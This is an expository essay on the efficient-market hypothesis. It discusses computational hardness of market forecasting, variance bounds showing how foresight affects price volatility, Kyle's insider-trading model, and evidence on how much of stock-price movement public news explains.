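Some predictable patterns might survive because finding them requires too much calculation. Computer scientists count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve fast in this sense, and NP is the set for which it can check a proposed solution fast. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

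This problem is NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of others. A fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all. It would also mean that P = NP, so every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that VP ≠ VNP had been considered a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Fortnow wrote in December that P versus NP was still open and that nobody should expect AI to settle it soon.

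*Towards Understanding the Predictability of Stock Markets* (Aspnes, Fischer and colleagues, 2000) applies these ideas to a toy market with one stock. Each trader follows a rule that turns past prices into a decision to buy, sell or do nothing. In the simplest version, the price rises one step if buyers outnumber sellers and falls one step if sellers outnumber buyers. The forecaster knows the possible rules and the price history, but not how many traders follow each rule. The forecaster can learn something about those numbers from each day's price. For example, if the followers of rules A and B bought on Monday while the followers of C sold, and the price rose, then A and B together have more followers than C.

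When very many traders follow only a few rules, the only unknowns are the few numbers of traders following each rule, and a fast method can estimate the chance of a rise tomorrow to any desired accuracy. If every trader may have a different rule, each rule has either one follower or none, and 50 rules allow about a million billion combinations. Aspnes and colleagues proved that a suitable choice of rules and price history can imitate any logic circuit, so forecasting the next move in this case is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and probably harder. Every rule in the hard cases is a fixed schedule of trades that ignores the price, so the difficulty does not come from traders reacting to one another.

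A share price could therefore follow largely from facts a forecaster already has and still look random to every practical forecasting method. No one knows whether any real share is like this. Aspnes and colleagues found that about a quarter of their simulated price charts from one set of runs looked strikingly like those of technology shares, but they judged this by eye. Those simulations also used only two trading styles, following the trend and betting against it, so they are not evidence that real markets contain the many different rules the hard case requires.

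Maymin (2009) made a much bolder claim in the title of his paper, *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*. Traders have to search past prices to find a profitable pattern. Checking one trading rule takes a single pass through the data, but the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the length of the price history they use. If P = NP, Maymin argued, traders could find every profitable pattern quickly and trade on it until it disappeared. If P ≠ NP, the search will eventually need more computing power than exists on earth, and patterns will remain in past prices.

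The simplest version of the problem is easy, as Maymin conceded. In this version, a rule looks at the last three days of one share's price and either buys or stays out. Adding up the returns that followed each three-day pattern in the data, such as up-up-down, gives the best rule, which is to buy after the patterns with a positive total. Maymin made the problem hard by adding a limited budget to spread over many shares, which turns the search into the NP-complete problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. The number of days a rule looks back on must also grow with the length of the data.

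Maymin argued for the other half of the claim, that an efficient market would make P equal to NP, by translating a logic puzzle into share orders. Each clause of the puzzle becomes an order to trade any one of three shares, and once one trade goes through, the other two are cancelled. If the puzzle has a solution, traders in a perfectly efficient market should find a profitable way to fill all the orders. No exchange offers this type of order across different shares, and Maymin assumes that efficiency includes an unlimited ability to solve puzzles.

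The step from these proofs to real markets is weak. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it rules out a fast method that works on every possible input (assuming P ≠ NP) but not one that works on nearly all the inputs people meet. For example, well-known methods for the bag-packing problem quickly get within 1% of the best answer. Maymin replied that even a few undiscovered strategies would be worth a fortune. But a trader who can quickly find a strategy 99% as profitable as the best one has not missed much. Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that we are running out of real-world problems that would need P = NP. He also predicted that a new algorithm for logic puzzles, which refutes a long-standing conjecture about how slow such algorithms must be, will never beat the solvers people already use.

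A shortage of data is a more serious obstacle than a shortage of computing power. Maymin suggested that investors with a history of n days might test rules that look back n/20 days. With a thousand days of prices, the rules would look back 50 days, and there are about a million billion possible 50-day patterns of ups and downs. A thousand days of prices for 500 shares contain fewer than half a million 50-day stretches, so almost all the patterns are missing from the data, and nearly all the others appear only once. An infinitely fast computer could find the rule that would have earned the most in the past, but there would be too little data to determine whether that rule would work again.

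As evidence, Maymin reports that profits from momentum trading rose from −6.56% in 1927–1940 to 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the amount of recorded price data grew about fourteenfold. Three periods are too few to separate the effect of more data from the effects of other changes between the Depression and the 1980s. Maymin partly acknowledged this by calling the figures an illustration.

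Computational hardness can also support the opposite conclusion, that markets are efficient in practice. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) offers a proof that using all available market information is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among problems thought to be even harder than the NP-complete ones. The paper concludes that markets may be efficient in practice because this difficulty prevents anyone from extracting a profit from past prices. Maymin and this paper disagree mostly about what "efficient" means. An undiscovered pattern is an inefficiency if prices must reflect everything that follows from the data, but not if efficiency means only that nobody can earn an excess return. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) builds on Maymin to argue that no market can be both efficient and competitive, so the doubts about Maymin's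 result apply to it too.

### Efficient for whom?

Traders with the same public information about a company can draw different conclusions from it, just as a grandmaster can see a win that a beginner misses in the same chess position. Samuelson's proof assumes that the market draws every correct conclusion from its information, but real traders don't. The weak and semi-strong forms of the efficient-market hypothesis specify which information prices reflect, but not how well anyone has to reason about it.

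Ordinary investors face a market that seems smarter than they are. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* uses the stock market to help readers imagine something smarter than any human. A commenter on *The EMH Aten't Dead*, a 2020 essay defending the hypothesis, pointed out that the market also protects bad investors. They lose money to fees, taxes and needless trading, but they cannot reliably pick shares that will do much worse than average, because a hedge fund could then get rich by doing the opposite.

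A better reasoner might find the same market easy to beat. According to Stanford's business school, an "AI analyst" that used only public information to adjust mutual fund portfolios from 1990 to 2020 generated $17.1 million a quarter in returns above a benchmark, compared with the managers' $2.8 million. No manager in 1990 had such a tool, so the result does not show that anyone then missed a profit they could have made.

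Online critics of the hypothesis have taken this argument to its extreme. They argue that investors in a typical large US company between 2010 and 2020 did not require a return of more than 20% a year, and that a trader far more intelligent than any human could surely have earned much more than that by trading only that company's shares, even with information that was a year old. They conclude that the expected price change, given public information, was nowhere near the required return, so the market was not even weakly efficient in the traditional sense.

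The premise is easier to accept than it sounds. If a share's daily returns have a volatility of 1.5%, it typically moves about 1.2% a day. Someone who predicts the direction correctly on 55% of days, and buys or bets against the share accordingly, gains on average 10% (55% minus 45%) of 1.2%, or 0.12% a day. That compounds to about 35% a year before trading costs. But 55% is a high rate. In Elm Wealth's experiment, the students who saw the next day's front page were right on only 51.5% of their trades. Nobody knows how much of a share's daily movement even a perfect reasoner could predict from public facts, because some of it depends on events not yet settled. The percentage gain would also shrink as the trader invested more, since large orders move the price.

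If the premise is right, it refutes the claim that prices contain everything that public information implies. That claim was never plausible. If it were true, the share price of a small drug company would reflect whether its new drug works before any trial was run, as far as published chemistry and biology could settle the question. The premise does not refute the claim that no one trading in those years could expect to beat the market after costs, which is the claim that matters to someone choosing between a fund manager and an index fund. Under Timmermann and Granger's rule, a test of efficiency must rest on profits someone could have made at the time, so the profits of a trader who did not exist then do not count.

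Such a trader would also keep this advantage only if no other trader were equally capable. If several such traders competed, the price would soon reflect whatever they had all worked out, and even they could not forecast its changes.

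## Would predictability make markets less volatile?

Competition among traders removes the price moves they can foresee, and people sometimes turn this into an argument from volatility:

1. Traders who foresee a price move act on it at once.
2. Their trades leave less of the move to happen later.
3. If everyone could foresee price moves, prices would therefore be calm.
4. Prices are not calm.
5. Therefore nobody can foresee price moves.

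The opening steps are Fama's argument about competition, and they hold as long as traders trust the forecast and have the money to act on it. The claim that shared foresight would calm prices is much weaker. It is true only for some measures of volatility, and even then the effect is large only if the shared forecast reaches very far ahead. The conclusion is separately flawed because it assumes that nobody could have foreseen what the market as a whole failed to foresee.

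### A forecast moves the jump

Suppose a court will rule on a company's patent in a month. Each share will be worth $120 if the company wins and $80 if it loses. The two outcomes are equally likely, and for simplicity investors require no return for waiting. The share trades at $100, and on the day of the ruling it rises or falls by $20.

Now suppose a forecaster everyone trusts publishes the outcome today. The price jumps to $120 or $80 today instead of on the day of the ruling.

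A less reliable forecast splits the price jump between the forecast and the ruling. If the forecaster is right 80% of the time, a favourable forecast moves the price to 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = $112, and an unfavourable one moves it to $88. After a favourable forecast, the ruling usually adds $8 and occasionally takes off $32.

| Forecast a month early | Standard deviation of the move on the forecast | Standard deviation of the move on the ruling | Sum of the two variances |
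|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 | 400 |
| Right 80% of the time | $12 | $16 | 400 |
| Certain | $20 | $0 | 400 |

The total variance stays at 400 because the price is a martingale. Its successive changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the total change from $100 to the final value, and the forecast does not affect the final value. If the news leaked out evenly over twenty trading days, each day's move would have a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of about $4.50. The market would look calmer judged by its worst day, but its volatility over the month would be the same.

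Routine forecasts don't reduce volatility either. Suppose the company faces a new ruling every month that moves its share price by $20, and the forecaster always publishes the outcome one month ahead. The price still jumps by $20 every month, but in response to the forecast of next month's ruling. The forecast is news because nobody knew beforehand what it would be.

In 1989 the financial economist Stephen Ross analysed how the speed at which information arrives affects prices in markets with no riskless profits. He extended Samuelson's theorem and found conditions under which the timing of news does not affect an asset's value. The patent example meets these conditions, since the share is worth $100 today whether investors will learn the outcome tomorrow or in a month. Ross showed that the conditions resemble those behind Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller's theorems, under which a company's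 value in an idealised market does not depend on how much of its money it borrows.

Those theorems take the company's future earnings as given, but an early forecast can change those earnings. If the company learns that it will lose and uses the month to redesign its product, a defeat might leave the share worth $85 instead of $80. The share is then worth $102.50 beforehand, and the jump shrinks to $17.50 because the redesign reduces the damage from losing.

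News that arrives in rare, large lumps need not make prices more volatile overall, as Shiller (1981) showed in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* In one example, each year's dividend is independent of the others, and the public learns it in advance only one year in n. With n = 4, the kurtosis of the price is four times that of a bell curve, or 12, which is close to the figure for S&P 500 returns in the 2000s. Yet the standard deviation of the price surprises is half what it would be if the public learned every dividend in advance. In the other three years, the surprise comes in the dividend itself and does not affect the price.

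### Better information spreads prices out

Most shares pay dividends indefinitely, with no final ruling to settle their value, so investors are always learning about both near and distant payments. Let p be the market price and p* the perfect-foresight price, which the share would have if investors knew all its future dividends. Assume for now that the discount rate never changes. If investors use their information as well as possible, p is their best forecast of p*, and the forecast error is u = p* − p.

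This error cannot be correlated with the price. If prices tended to be too high whenever they were high, traders could improve their forecast by marking high prices down. Variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so

variance of p* = variance of p + variance of u

The variance of u cannot be negative, so the price cannot vary more than the perfect-foresight price. Porter and LeRoy (1981), in *The Present-Value Relation*, and Shiller derived limits of this kind independently. The inequality became famous as a test of efficiency because US share prices appeared to break it by a wide margin.

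The variance of p* is the variance of the price plus the variance of the error, and it depends only on the dividends. Better information reduces the variance of the error, so the variance of the price must rise by the same amount. For example, a hundred companies might be awaiting separate patent rulings. Investors who know nothing about the outcomes price them all at $100, while investors who know the outcomes price about half at $120 and the rest at $80. Similarly, someone who knows only the average July temperature gives the same forecast every day, while a skilled forecaster's predictions vary almost as much as the weather does.

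If calm means that prices stay within a narrow range, the argument is therefore backwards. Better foresight would spread a market's prices more widely, up to the limit set by the dividends.

### Better information shrinks surprises, slowly

People who call markets volatile usually mean that prices jump, so price changes matter more than price levels. Changes are also mathematically safer to work with, because if dividends don't return to a fixed average or trend, the variance of the price level grows without limit and the inequality above is meaningless.

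Consider first the surprise in each year's gain, meaning the part of the price change plus dividend that investors did not expect. West (1988), in *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility*, proved that surprises have a smaller variance when the market knows more, even if dividends wander. The proof rests on an equation for the gap between the two prices:

p* − p = βe₁ + β²e₂ + β³e₃ + …

The discount factor β is the value today of $1 due in a year, and e₁, e₂ and so on are the surprises of the coming years. The gap between the price and its perfect-foresight value is the sum of these surprises, each discounted to today. Surprises in different years are uncorrelated, so the variance of the gap is the variance of one surprise multiplied by β²/(1 − β²). Better information reduces the variance of the gap but doesn't change the multiplier, so the variance of the surprises must fall too.

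For β = 0.95, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 5.3%, the multiplier is 9.26. Combining this with the equation for price levels gives

variance of p* = variance of p + 9.26 × variance of a surprise

LeRoy and Steigerwald (1995), in the survey chapter *Volatility*, use a version of this relation. Foresight adds variance to price levels and removes the same amount from surprises. As foresight becomes complete, the variance of returns falls to zero, and every share would earn exactly the discount rate every year. In this sense, the third step of the argument is right.

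The patent example seems to contradict West because it left out interest, so the early forecast did not shrink the jump at all. At 5.3% a year, a $20 gain due in a month is worth $19.91 today, so hearing about it a month early makes almost no difference to the size of the jump. A $20 gain due in ten years is worth $11.97 today, and the rest of the $20 comes gradually, as part of the ordinary return on the share.

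Foresight makes returns less volatile only through this discounting, so investors would have to know dividends many years ahead for it to have a large effect. If they always knew dividends exactly one year ahead, the standard deviation of surprises would fall by 5%. Ten years of exact foresight, which investors in real markets don't have, would reduce it by 40%, and halving it would take thirteen and a half years.

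West compared markets with the same dividends but different amounts of information about them. Shiller instead calculated how volatile price surprises could be, given only how much dividends vary. Price surprises are most volatile when news about dividends arrives smoothly and the size of the news about each future dividend is proportional to that dividend's weight in the price. If investors learn everything years ahead, discounting reduces the effect of each piece of news on the price. If they learn nothing until the company pays, each piece of news affects only one dividend. At Shiller's estimated discount rate of 4.8%, the standard deviation of price surprises can be at most about 3.2 times that of dividends.

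### Price changes can go either way

Volatility computed from total price changes is a slightly imprecise measure of surprises because it includes moves that investors expected, such as the fall in a stock's price after a dividend payment.

Engel (2004) proved in *Some New Variance Bounds for Asset Prices* that yearly changes in the market price vary at least as much as yearly changes in the perfect-foresight price. For price levels, the inequality is reversed, and the market price varies no more than the perfect-foresight price. Both can hold because the perfect-foresight price can move over a wide range if it moves gradually, while the market price stays in a narrower range but changes more abruptly.

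Engel's proof splits each price change into an expected part and an unexpected part. The expected part is the same for both prices, since the market price p is an unbiased forecast of the perfect-foresight price p*. The unexpected part is much smaller for the perfect-foresight price. Last year's perfect-foresight price was last year's dividend plus 0.95 times this year's perfect-foresight price. If investors a year ago underestimated this year's perfect-foresight price by $10, they underestimated last year's by $9.50, so they were wrong about the change by only 50 cents. The variance of this error is (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the variance of a surprise in the market price, or 2.6% when β = 0.95, which makes its standard deviation 16% as large.

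This reduction in volatility shrinks over longer periods and can reverse. Engel considered dividends that follow a random walk, so every rise or fall is permanent. By his formula, with β = 0.95, perfect foresight reduces the standard deviation of price changes to 16% of its value without foresight over one year, 47% over ten years and 70% over thirty. The price still has to move to its new level, and foresight only makes it start earlier. If instead each dividend is an independent draw, foresight lowers the variance of price changes over one year, leaves it unchanged over two and raises it over any longer period. Over ten years it roughly doubles the standard deviation.

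Engel used the price just before the company pays the current dividend. Economists more often use the price just after payment, and Lansing (2015), in *On Variance Bounds for Asset Price Changes*, showed that this small difference can reverse the result even over a single year. In Lansing's simplest model, investors do not mind risk, and dividends follow the rule

next dividend = ρ × this dividend + (1 − ρ) × average dividend + shock

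The number ρ (rho) measures how long a shock lasts. At ρ = 1 shocks are permanent, and at ρ = 0 each one affects a single dividend. If investors initially know only past and present dividends, perfect foresight changes the variance of yearly price changes as follows:

variance with foresight = variance without it + [2β²σ² ÷ ((1 − βρ)²(1 + β))] × [1 − ρ(1 + β)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the dividend shocks. The sign of the last bracket determines whether foresight makes price changes smaller or larger. Foresight makes them smaller when ρ(1 + β) is above 1, larger when it is below 1, and no different when it equals 1. With β = 0.95, the dividing line is ρ = 0.513.

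Suppose dividend shocks have a standard deviation of $1. At ρ = 1, the market price is 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 times the dividend, so a $1 shock moves the price by $19 and the variance of price changes is 361. The formula adds 370.3 × (1 − 1.95) = −351.7, leaving a variance of 9.3. Foresight therefore lowers the standard deviation from $19 to $3.04. At ρ = 0.2, the variance without foresight is 0.092, and the formula adds 1.411 × (1 − 0.39) = 0.861. Foresight then raises the standard deviation from $0.30 to $0.98.

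Lansing also derived the case in which investors see exactly one year ahead. The table gives the standard deviation of yearly price changes in dollars, calculated from Lansing's formulas.

| ρ | Investors know no dividends in advance | They know next year's dividend | They know all future dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 19.00 | 3.04 |
| 0.9 | 6.05 | 6.72 | 1.83 |
| 0.513 | 1.09 | 2.13 | 1.09 |
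| 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.51 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.96 |

When a shock permanently raises dividends, the price in a market without foresight jumps at once to reflect all the higher dividends to come. With complete foresight, the price would already have been rising gradually for decades, because investors knew that the higher dividends were coming. When shocks fade quickly, prices barely react without foresight, since investors can infer little about the next dividend from one good one. Foresight makes prices move more in this case, because investors react to temporary changes in dividends before they happen.

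In the extreme case of ρ = 0, good and bad years come entirely at random. Suppose dividends average $5. Without foresight, the price just after each payment is always $95, because expected future dividends are always the same. Now suppose everyone knows that next year's dividend will be $6 and that later ones will be $5. The price is $95.95 this year and, as everyone expects, falls to $95 after the payment, so foresight makes the price move when it would otherwise have stayed constant.

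Foresight can make returns steadier even as it makes prices more volatile. The buyer at $95.95 receives $6 and keeps a share worth $95, a return of 5.26%, which is exactly the discount rate. Without foresight, the buyer would have paid $95 and earned an unexpectedly high 6.3%. A price can therefore be volatile without being surprising.

According to West's estimates, as reported by Engel, US dividends are close to a random walk, which means ρ is near 1. At such values, complete foresight would make yearly price changes much less volatile, but this reduction requires foresight decades ahead. At ρ = 1, knowing only next year's dividend does not change the volatility of price changes.

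### Investors who dislike risk

Lansing's second model drops the assumption that investors do not mind risk. Its investors live off their dividends, and when their consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar becomes worth about α% less to them, where α is their coefficient of risk aversion.

A forecast of higher dividends for everyone then has two effects. Investors expect more money, which raises share prices. They also expect to be richer, so future money is worth less to them, which lowers share prices. At α = 1 the effects cancel exactly. Prices stay in a fixed ratio to dividends, and the volatility of percentage price changes is the same however much investors know. When α is below 1, the first effect is larger, and foresight makes prices less volatile, as in Engel's proof. When α is above 1, the second effect is larger, so good news about future dividends lowers prices today, and foresight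 can make prices more volatile. If dividend growth is unpredictable from its own past and α = 2, knowing the next dividend multiplies the standard deviation of percentage price changes by about 2.2, and knowing all future dividends multiplies it by about 2.

The effect of foresight on volatility can reverse a second time. Lansing fitted the model to US consumption growth between 1930 and 2012. In a variant with more persistent growth, complete foresight raised volatility for α between 1 and 3.9 and lowered it again for α above 3.9.

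In the main version, when investors foresee dividends one year ahead without error, price changes become as volatile as those of the real S&P 500, about 19% a year, once α reaches about 5.4. The model is very simplified, with one representative investor and a kind of good news that lowers share prices. Still, it undermines the inference that volatile prices mean investors lack foresight, because foresight causes part of the volatility in this model.

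### One forecaster in a restless market

If the return investors require is fairly steady, large surprises in returns show that the people whose trades set the price did not foresee them. This does not establish the argument's much stronger conclusion that nobody could have foreseen them, because someone else may have.

Kyle (1985) modelled this situation in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. One trader, the insider, knows what an asset will be worth at the end of the day. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers fill all the orders but see only their total, so they cannot tell who placed them. Because market makers compete with one another, they set the price at the asset's expected value given that total.

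Suppose that before trading, the asset's value has an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $20, and the noise traders' combined order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In Kyle's solution for a single round of trading, the market makers raise the price by 1 cent for each share of net buying, and the insider buys 50 shares for every dollar by which the true value exceeds $100. If the true value is $120, the insider buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price to $110 on average and gives an expected profit of $10,000. Buying 2,000 shares would raise the average price to $120 and leave no expected profit, so the insider deliberately leaves half the error in the price.

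The variance of the price in this round is 200, half of the initial 400. The other 200 appears when the true value becomes public. Without the insider, orders would carry no information, so the price would stay at $100 throughout trading and the whole 400 would appear at the announcement. The insider, who forecasts the value perfectly, therefore makes the market more volatile before the announcement and less volatile when it comes. The total doesn't change, as with the published forecast in the patent case.

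If noise trading doubles, the insider doubles the order and earns twice as much, but price volatility stays the same. The random trades hide the informed ones, and the noise traders pay for the insider's profit.

Kyle also let the insider trade continuously during the day. The insider buys or sells gradually, so that information enters the price at a constant rate. By the close the price has reached the true value, and the insider's expected profit is $20,000, twice the profit from a single round. The market makers see a price with no drift, whose changes follow Brownian motion. The insider knows all along where the price will end but not the path it will take, because noise traders cause most of the movement from moment to moment. The insider's trades are small by comparison, but they consistently push the price in the same direction.

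The insider is like the engineer who examined the coin. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016) modelled a market without a closing date in which traders choose how much information to produce, and found that prices still follow a martingale, but their volatility changes over time.

An insider may reveal even less than in Kyle's model. Laffont and Maskin (1990) argue in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Insider Trading on the Stock Market* that a large informed trader will typically want to keep the price from revealing any private information, provided the asset's return does not vary too much. Kyle's insider also has a deadline, after which the information is worthless. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* instead models an announcement that comes at a random time, so the insider has no fixed date by which to use up the information, and it is unclear whether the price ever fully reflects it.

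The need for secrecy limits what such a forecaster can earn. The profit in Kyle's model depends on how much noise trading there is to hide the forecaster's trades, and rivals with the same knowledge would soon compete that profit away. But we can't tell from the volatility of prices whether such a forecaster exists. If the news in Kyle's continuous market reached the whole public at a steady rate, with no insider, the price would follow the same kind of Brownian motion, with the same variance of 400 over the day.

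## How much of market movement is news

Prices can be volatile in an efficient market if there are good reasons for the moves. If prices reflect what investors know, they should change when investors learn something about future payments or revise the return they require, and hardly at all otherwise. Economists have tested this by comparing prices with the dividends companies later paid and by checking whether prices move when there is news.

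### Prices and the dividends that followed

Shiller could calculate the perfect-foresight price for past years because the later dividends were already known. For the S&P index from 1871 to 1979, he removed inflation and the long-run growth trend from prices and dividends, then worked backwards from 1979, discounting at about 4.5% a year. Nobody knew the dividends after 1978, so he used the average price over the whole period as the 1979 value. This guess hardly matters for the early years, because at that rate a dollar in 1979 was worth less than a cent in 1871.

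If the discount rate is constant, an efficient price cannot vary more than the perfect-foresight price, but US prices varied far more. The table gives standard deviations, in index points, from Shiller's 1980 working paper, which also covers a modified Dow Jones index of 30 large companies.

| | S&P, 1871–1979 | Dow Jones, 1928–1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 47.2 | 595.6 |
| Perfect-foresight price | 7.5 | 44.2 |
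| Yearly price surprises | 24.6 | 401.8 |
| Largest surprises the dividends allow | 4.2 | 49.8 |

Actual prices were about 6 to 13 times as volatile as these limits allow. Even the Great Depression hardly affected the perfect-foresight price, because S&P dividends were 10% to 25% below trend for only four years in the 1930s.

Terry Marsh and Robert Merton challenged the assumption that dividends vary around a fixed trend. Managers like to keep dividends smooth, so they may raise them gradually after the share price has risen. If dividends are an average of past prices, Shiller's perfect-foresight price is in effect an average of the prices in the sample. An average varies less than the numbers in it, so the method would always find excess volatility, even in an efficient market.

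Allan Kleidon showed that a century of data can mislead even if dividends do return to a trend, because the perfect-foresight price moves so slowly that a hundred years may reveal only a small part of its range. *Bubbles, Fads and Stock Price Volatility Tests* (West, 1988) describes a simulation in which the true variance of the price was 0.81 times that of the perfect-foresight price, but Shiller's method gave 2.2 on average. Shiller replied that such errors were too small to explain the US figures. In Kleidon's simulations, a variance ratio of 25 occurred more than 10% of the time when dividends were 1.5% of the price, but at most 1% of the time when they were about 5%, their historical average.

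West's own test avoids the problem by using price surprises, which should be no larger than they would be if investors knew only past dividends. West estimated this limit from the dividend record and found that the variance of actual surprises was 5 to 10 times as large, or roughly 2 to 3 times in standard deviation. In simulated 100-year samples with no excess volatility, the method produced a variance ratio as high as 5 less than one time in twenty.

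Two other tests that allowed for wandering dividends, one of them Kleidon's, found little or no excess volatility. To check whether these tests could have detected it, West simulated a market in which fads push prices away from value and take nearly four years to fade by half. The fads caused more than half of the variance of yearly price changes, but Kleidon's test on one-year changes detected excess volatility in only 6 of 1,000 runs. West, who admits to being "hardly unbiased" as a participant in the dispute, concluded that the excess was real but much smaller than first reported. LeRoy (1990), in *Capital Market Efficiency*, agreed and repeated the economist Lawrence Summers's comparison with early studies linking smoking to lung disease, which had statistical flaws that exaggerated the link, while better studies found a weaker link.

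### The discount-rate answer

All of these tests assume that the return investors require stays constant over time. Defenders of efficiency reply that required returns vary, so prices can move a long way with no change in expected dividends.

Shiller had anticipated this answer. He pointed out that if the discount rate can take any value in any year, some series of rates will fit any prices, which makes the theory untestable. So he calculated how much the rate would have to vary to explain the S&P's movements, and found a standard deviation of at least 5.3 percentage points. Rates within two standard deviations of the average would then range from about −6% to 15% a year. He also recalculated the Dow's perfect-foresight price using actual short-term interest rates, which ranged from 0.5% to 9.9%. It still varied less than half as much as the actual price.

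In 1988 John Campbell and Shiller found a way to measure the two influences separately. If the price is high relative to dividends, then either dividends will grow unusually fast, later returns will be unusually low, or the price-dividend ratio will keep rising forever. This is almost true by arithmetic, so one can look back and see which happened. In his 2011 presidential address to the American Finance Association, John Cochrane concluded that for the US market as a whole, essentially all of the variation in the ratio corresponds to changes in later returns, and none to dividend growth.

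For individual firms, by contrast, news about future payments dominates returns, according to earlier work by Tuomo Vuolteenaho cited in *Accounting for News* (Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi, 2026). The two results are compatible because one company's good news and another's bad news largely cancel out in an index, whereas a change in the return that investors require on all shares does not.

The defenders' answer shows that expected returns vary, but not that they vary for good reasons. Suppose shares are very expensive and the next ten years bring returns of 2% a year. Investors may have knowingly accepted 2% because they felt safe, or they may have expected 12% and been wrong. Prices, dividends and returns are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart, which is the joint hypothesis problem again.

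One approach is to specify the required return in advance and test whether it fits prices. West reviewed models that tied it to short-term interest rates, to people's consumption and to the market's recent volatility. In most cases the variance of prices was still well above what the models allowed, up to 12 times as high in one study and up to 30 times in another. Some cases showed no significant excess, though, and a better model might remove the rest. West also conceded that the evidence for the rival explanation, fads among naive investors, was largely indirect, consisting mainly of the standard models' failures.

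Another way is to ask investors. Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer reported in 2014 that surveyed investors expected higher returns after prices had risen, even though returns after such rises tended to be lower. That favours the view that investors make mistakes, unless they trade on something other than the expectations they report.

### Looking for the news

In 1984, Richard Roll tested the link between prices and news in a market where it should be simplest, futures contracts on frozen orange juice. Their price should depend mainly on the risk of a freeze in Florida, because the number of orange trees changes slowly and, Roll argued, shifts in consumers' incomes or in the price of apple juice matter little. As LeRoy recounts, cold weather did raise the price, but it explained only a few percent of the variation. Florida is nowhere near freezing on most days, so the price should hardly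 have moved on those days, but it did.

In 1968 the New York Stock Exchange closed on a series of Wednesdays so brokers could catch up on paperwork. The rest of the economy worked as usual, so about as much news should have arrived as on any other Wednesday. Yet share prices varied less between Tuesday and Thursday than over two-day periods when the exchange was open. In 1986 Kenneth French and Richard Roll used these closures to study why prices move so much more during trading hours than when the exchange is closed.

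LeRoy takes the result as a sign that trading itself creates volatility, which would contradict market efficiency. French and Roll give more weight to private information. Analysts and traders do research to trade on it, so they may do less when the exchange is closed, and what they learn then cannot affect the price until it reopens. The Wednesday closures are good evidence that public news does not explain all price movement, but they do not show how much of the rest comes from private research and how much from noise.

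Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, measured the unexpected part of seven monthly series, including dividends, industrial production, inflation and interest rates, between 1926 and 1985. These surprises explained about a fifth of the variance of monthly returns on the whole US market. Investors may have known some facts before the statistics recorded them, so Cutler and colleagues also included the figures for the following two months, which raised the share to between 29% and 39%.

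Economic statistics leave out wars and elections, so Cutler and colleagues also picked 49 major events from 1941 to 1987. The market fell 4.4% after the attack on Pearl Harbor and 6.6% after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955. But the average move was only 1.5%, against 0.6% on all days, even though they had kept only events that the *New York Times* described as affecting the market. The variance of returns was 6.4 times as high on these days as on ordinary ones. For news to explain the market's usual volatility, an ordinary day would have to bring nearly a sixth as much news as one of these days, which they found hard to believe.

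Finally, Cutler and colleagues listed the 50 largest daily moves since 1946 and looked up how the *New York Times* explained them at the time. Some explanations were convincing, such as the outbreak of the Korean War. For the 6.7% fall on 3 September 1946, the newspaper found "no basic reason for the assault on prices". For the largest move, the 20.5% fall on 19 October 1987, it cited worries about the dollar and the trade deficit, neither of which was new. The researchers concluded that it would be hard to explain even half of the variance in share prices with public news. They acknowledged that investors might have responded to news that researchers missed, but thought anything important enough to move the whole market would have left traces in the press or the statistics.

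Language models can now process far more news than Cutler's team could read. Wang and colleagues used a model trained only on earlier text to process 466,000 reports of significant events that US companies filed between 2014 and 2023. The text explained 5.5% of the variance in returns on the day the market first reacted, after subtracting the overall market's movement. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) gave several models news about S&P 500 companies. The news explained between 0.25% and 0.82% of the variance in a share's own daily movement, on data not used to build the models.

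These figures understate the contribution of news. A model given a profit figure may have no information about what investors expected, and the students who saw the next day's front page struggled for the same reason. Wang and colleagues also measured only what a simple linear formula could extract from the text. Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, found considerably more evidence of a strong link between prices and information once they sorted news by type and tone.

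The unexplained part of a price move may also reflect real information about a company. Wang and colleagues compared event-day price moves with the growth of company sales over the following year. The part of the move that the text explained accounted for 28% of the relationship, far more than its 5.5% share of the variance. The unexplained part accounted for the other 72%, so investors were reacting to some real information that was not in the filings or that the formula failed to pick up.

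### Jumps without headlines

Daily returns cannot show whether a price moved just before or just after a piece of news. In *Stock price jumps* (2008), Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues therefore compared one-minute price changes in about 160 US shares with the Dow Jones news feed. They counted a one-minute move as a jump if it was more than four times the recent average size. The typical share jumped seven or eight times a day but had one news item every three days, so news about the company could have caused at most about one jump in twenty. With the threshold at eight times the average, a share jumped once every day and a half, and news could have caused at most half of the jumps.

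In practice, news caused fewer jumps, because most items had little effect. In the two minutes after an item appeared, a jump was only about twice as likely as usual. To allow for economic news that affects many companies, Joulin and colleagues also treated every minute in which about a tenth of the shares jumped together as if such news had caused the jumps. These minutes contained 13% of all jumps, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

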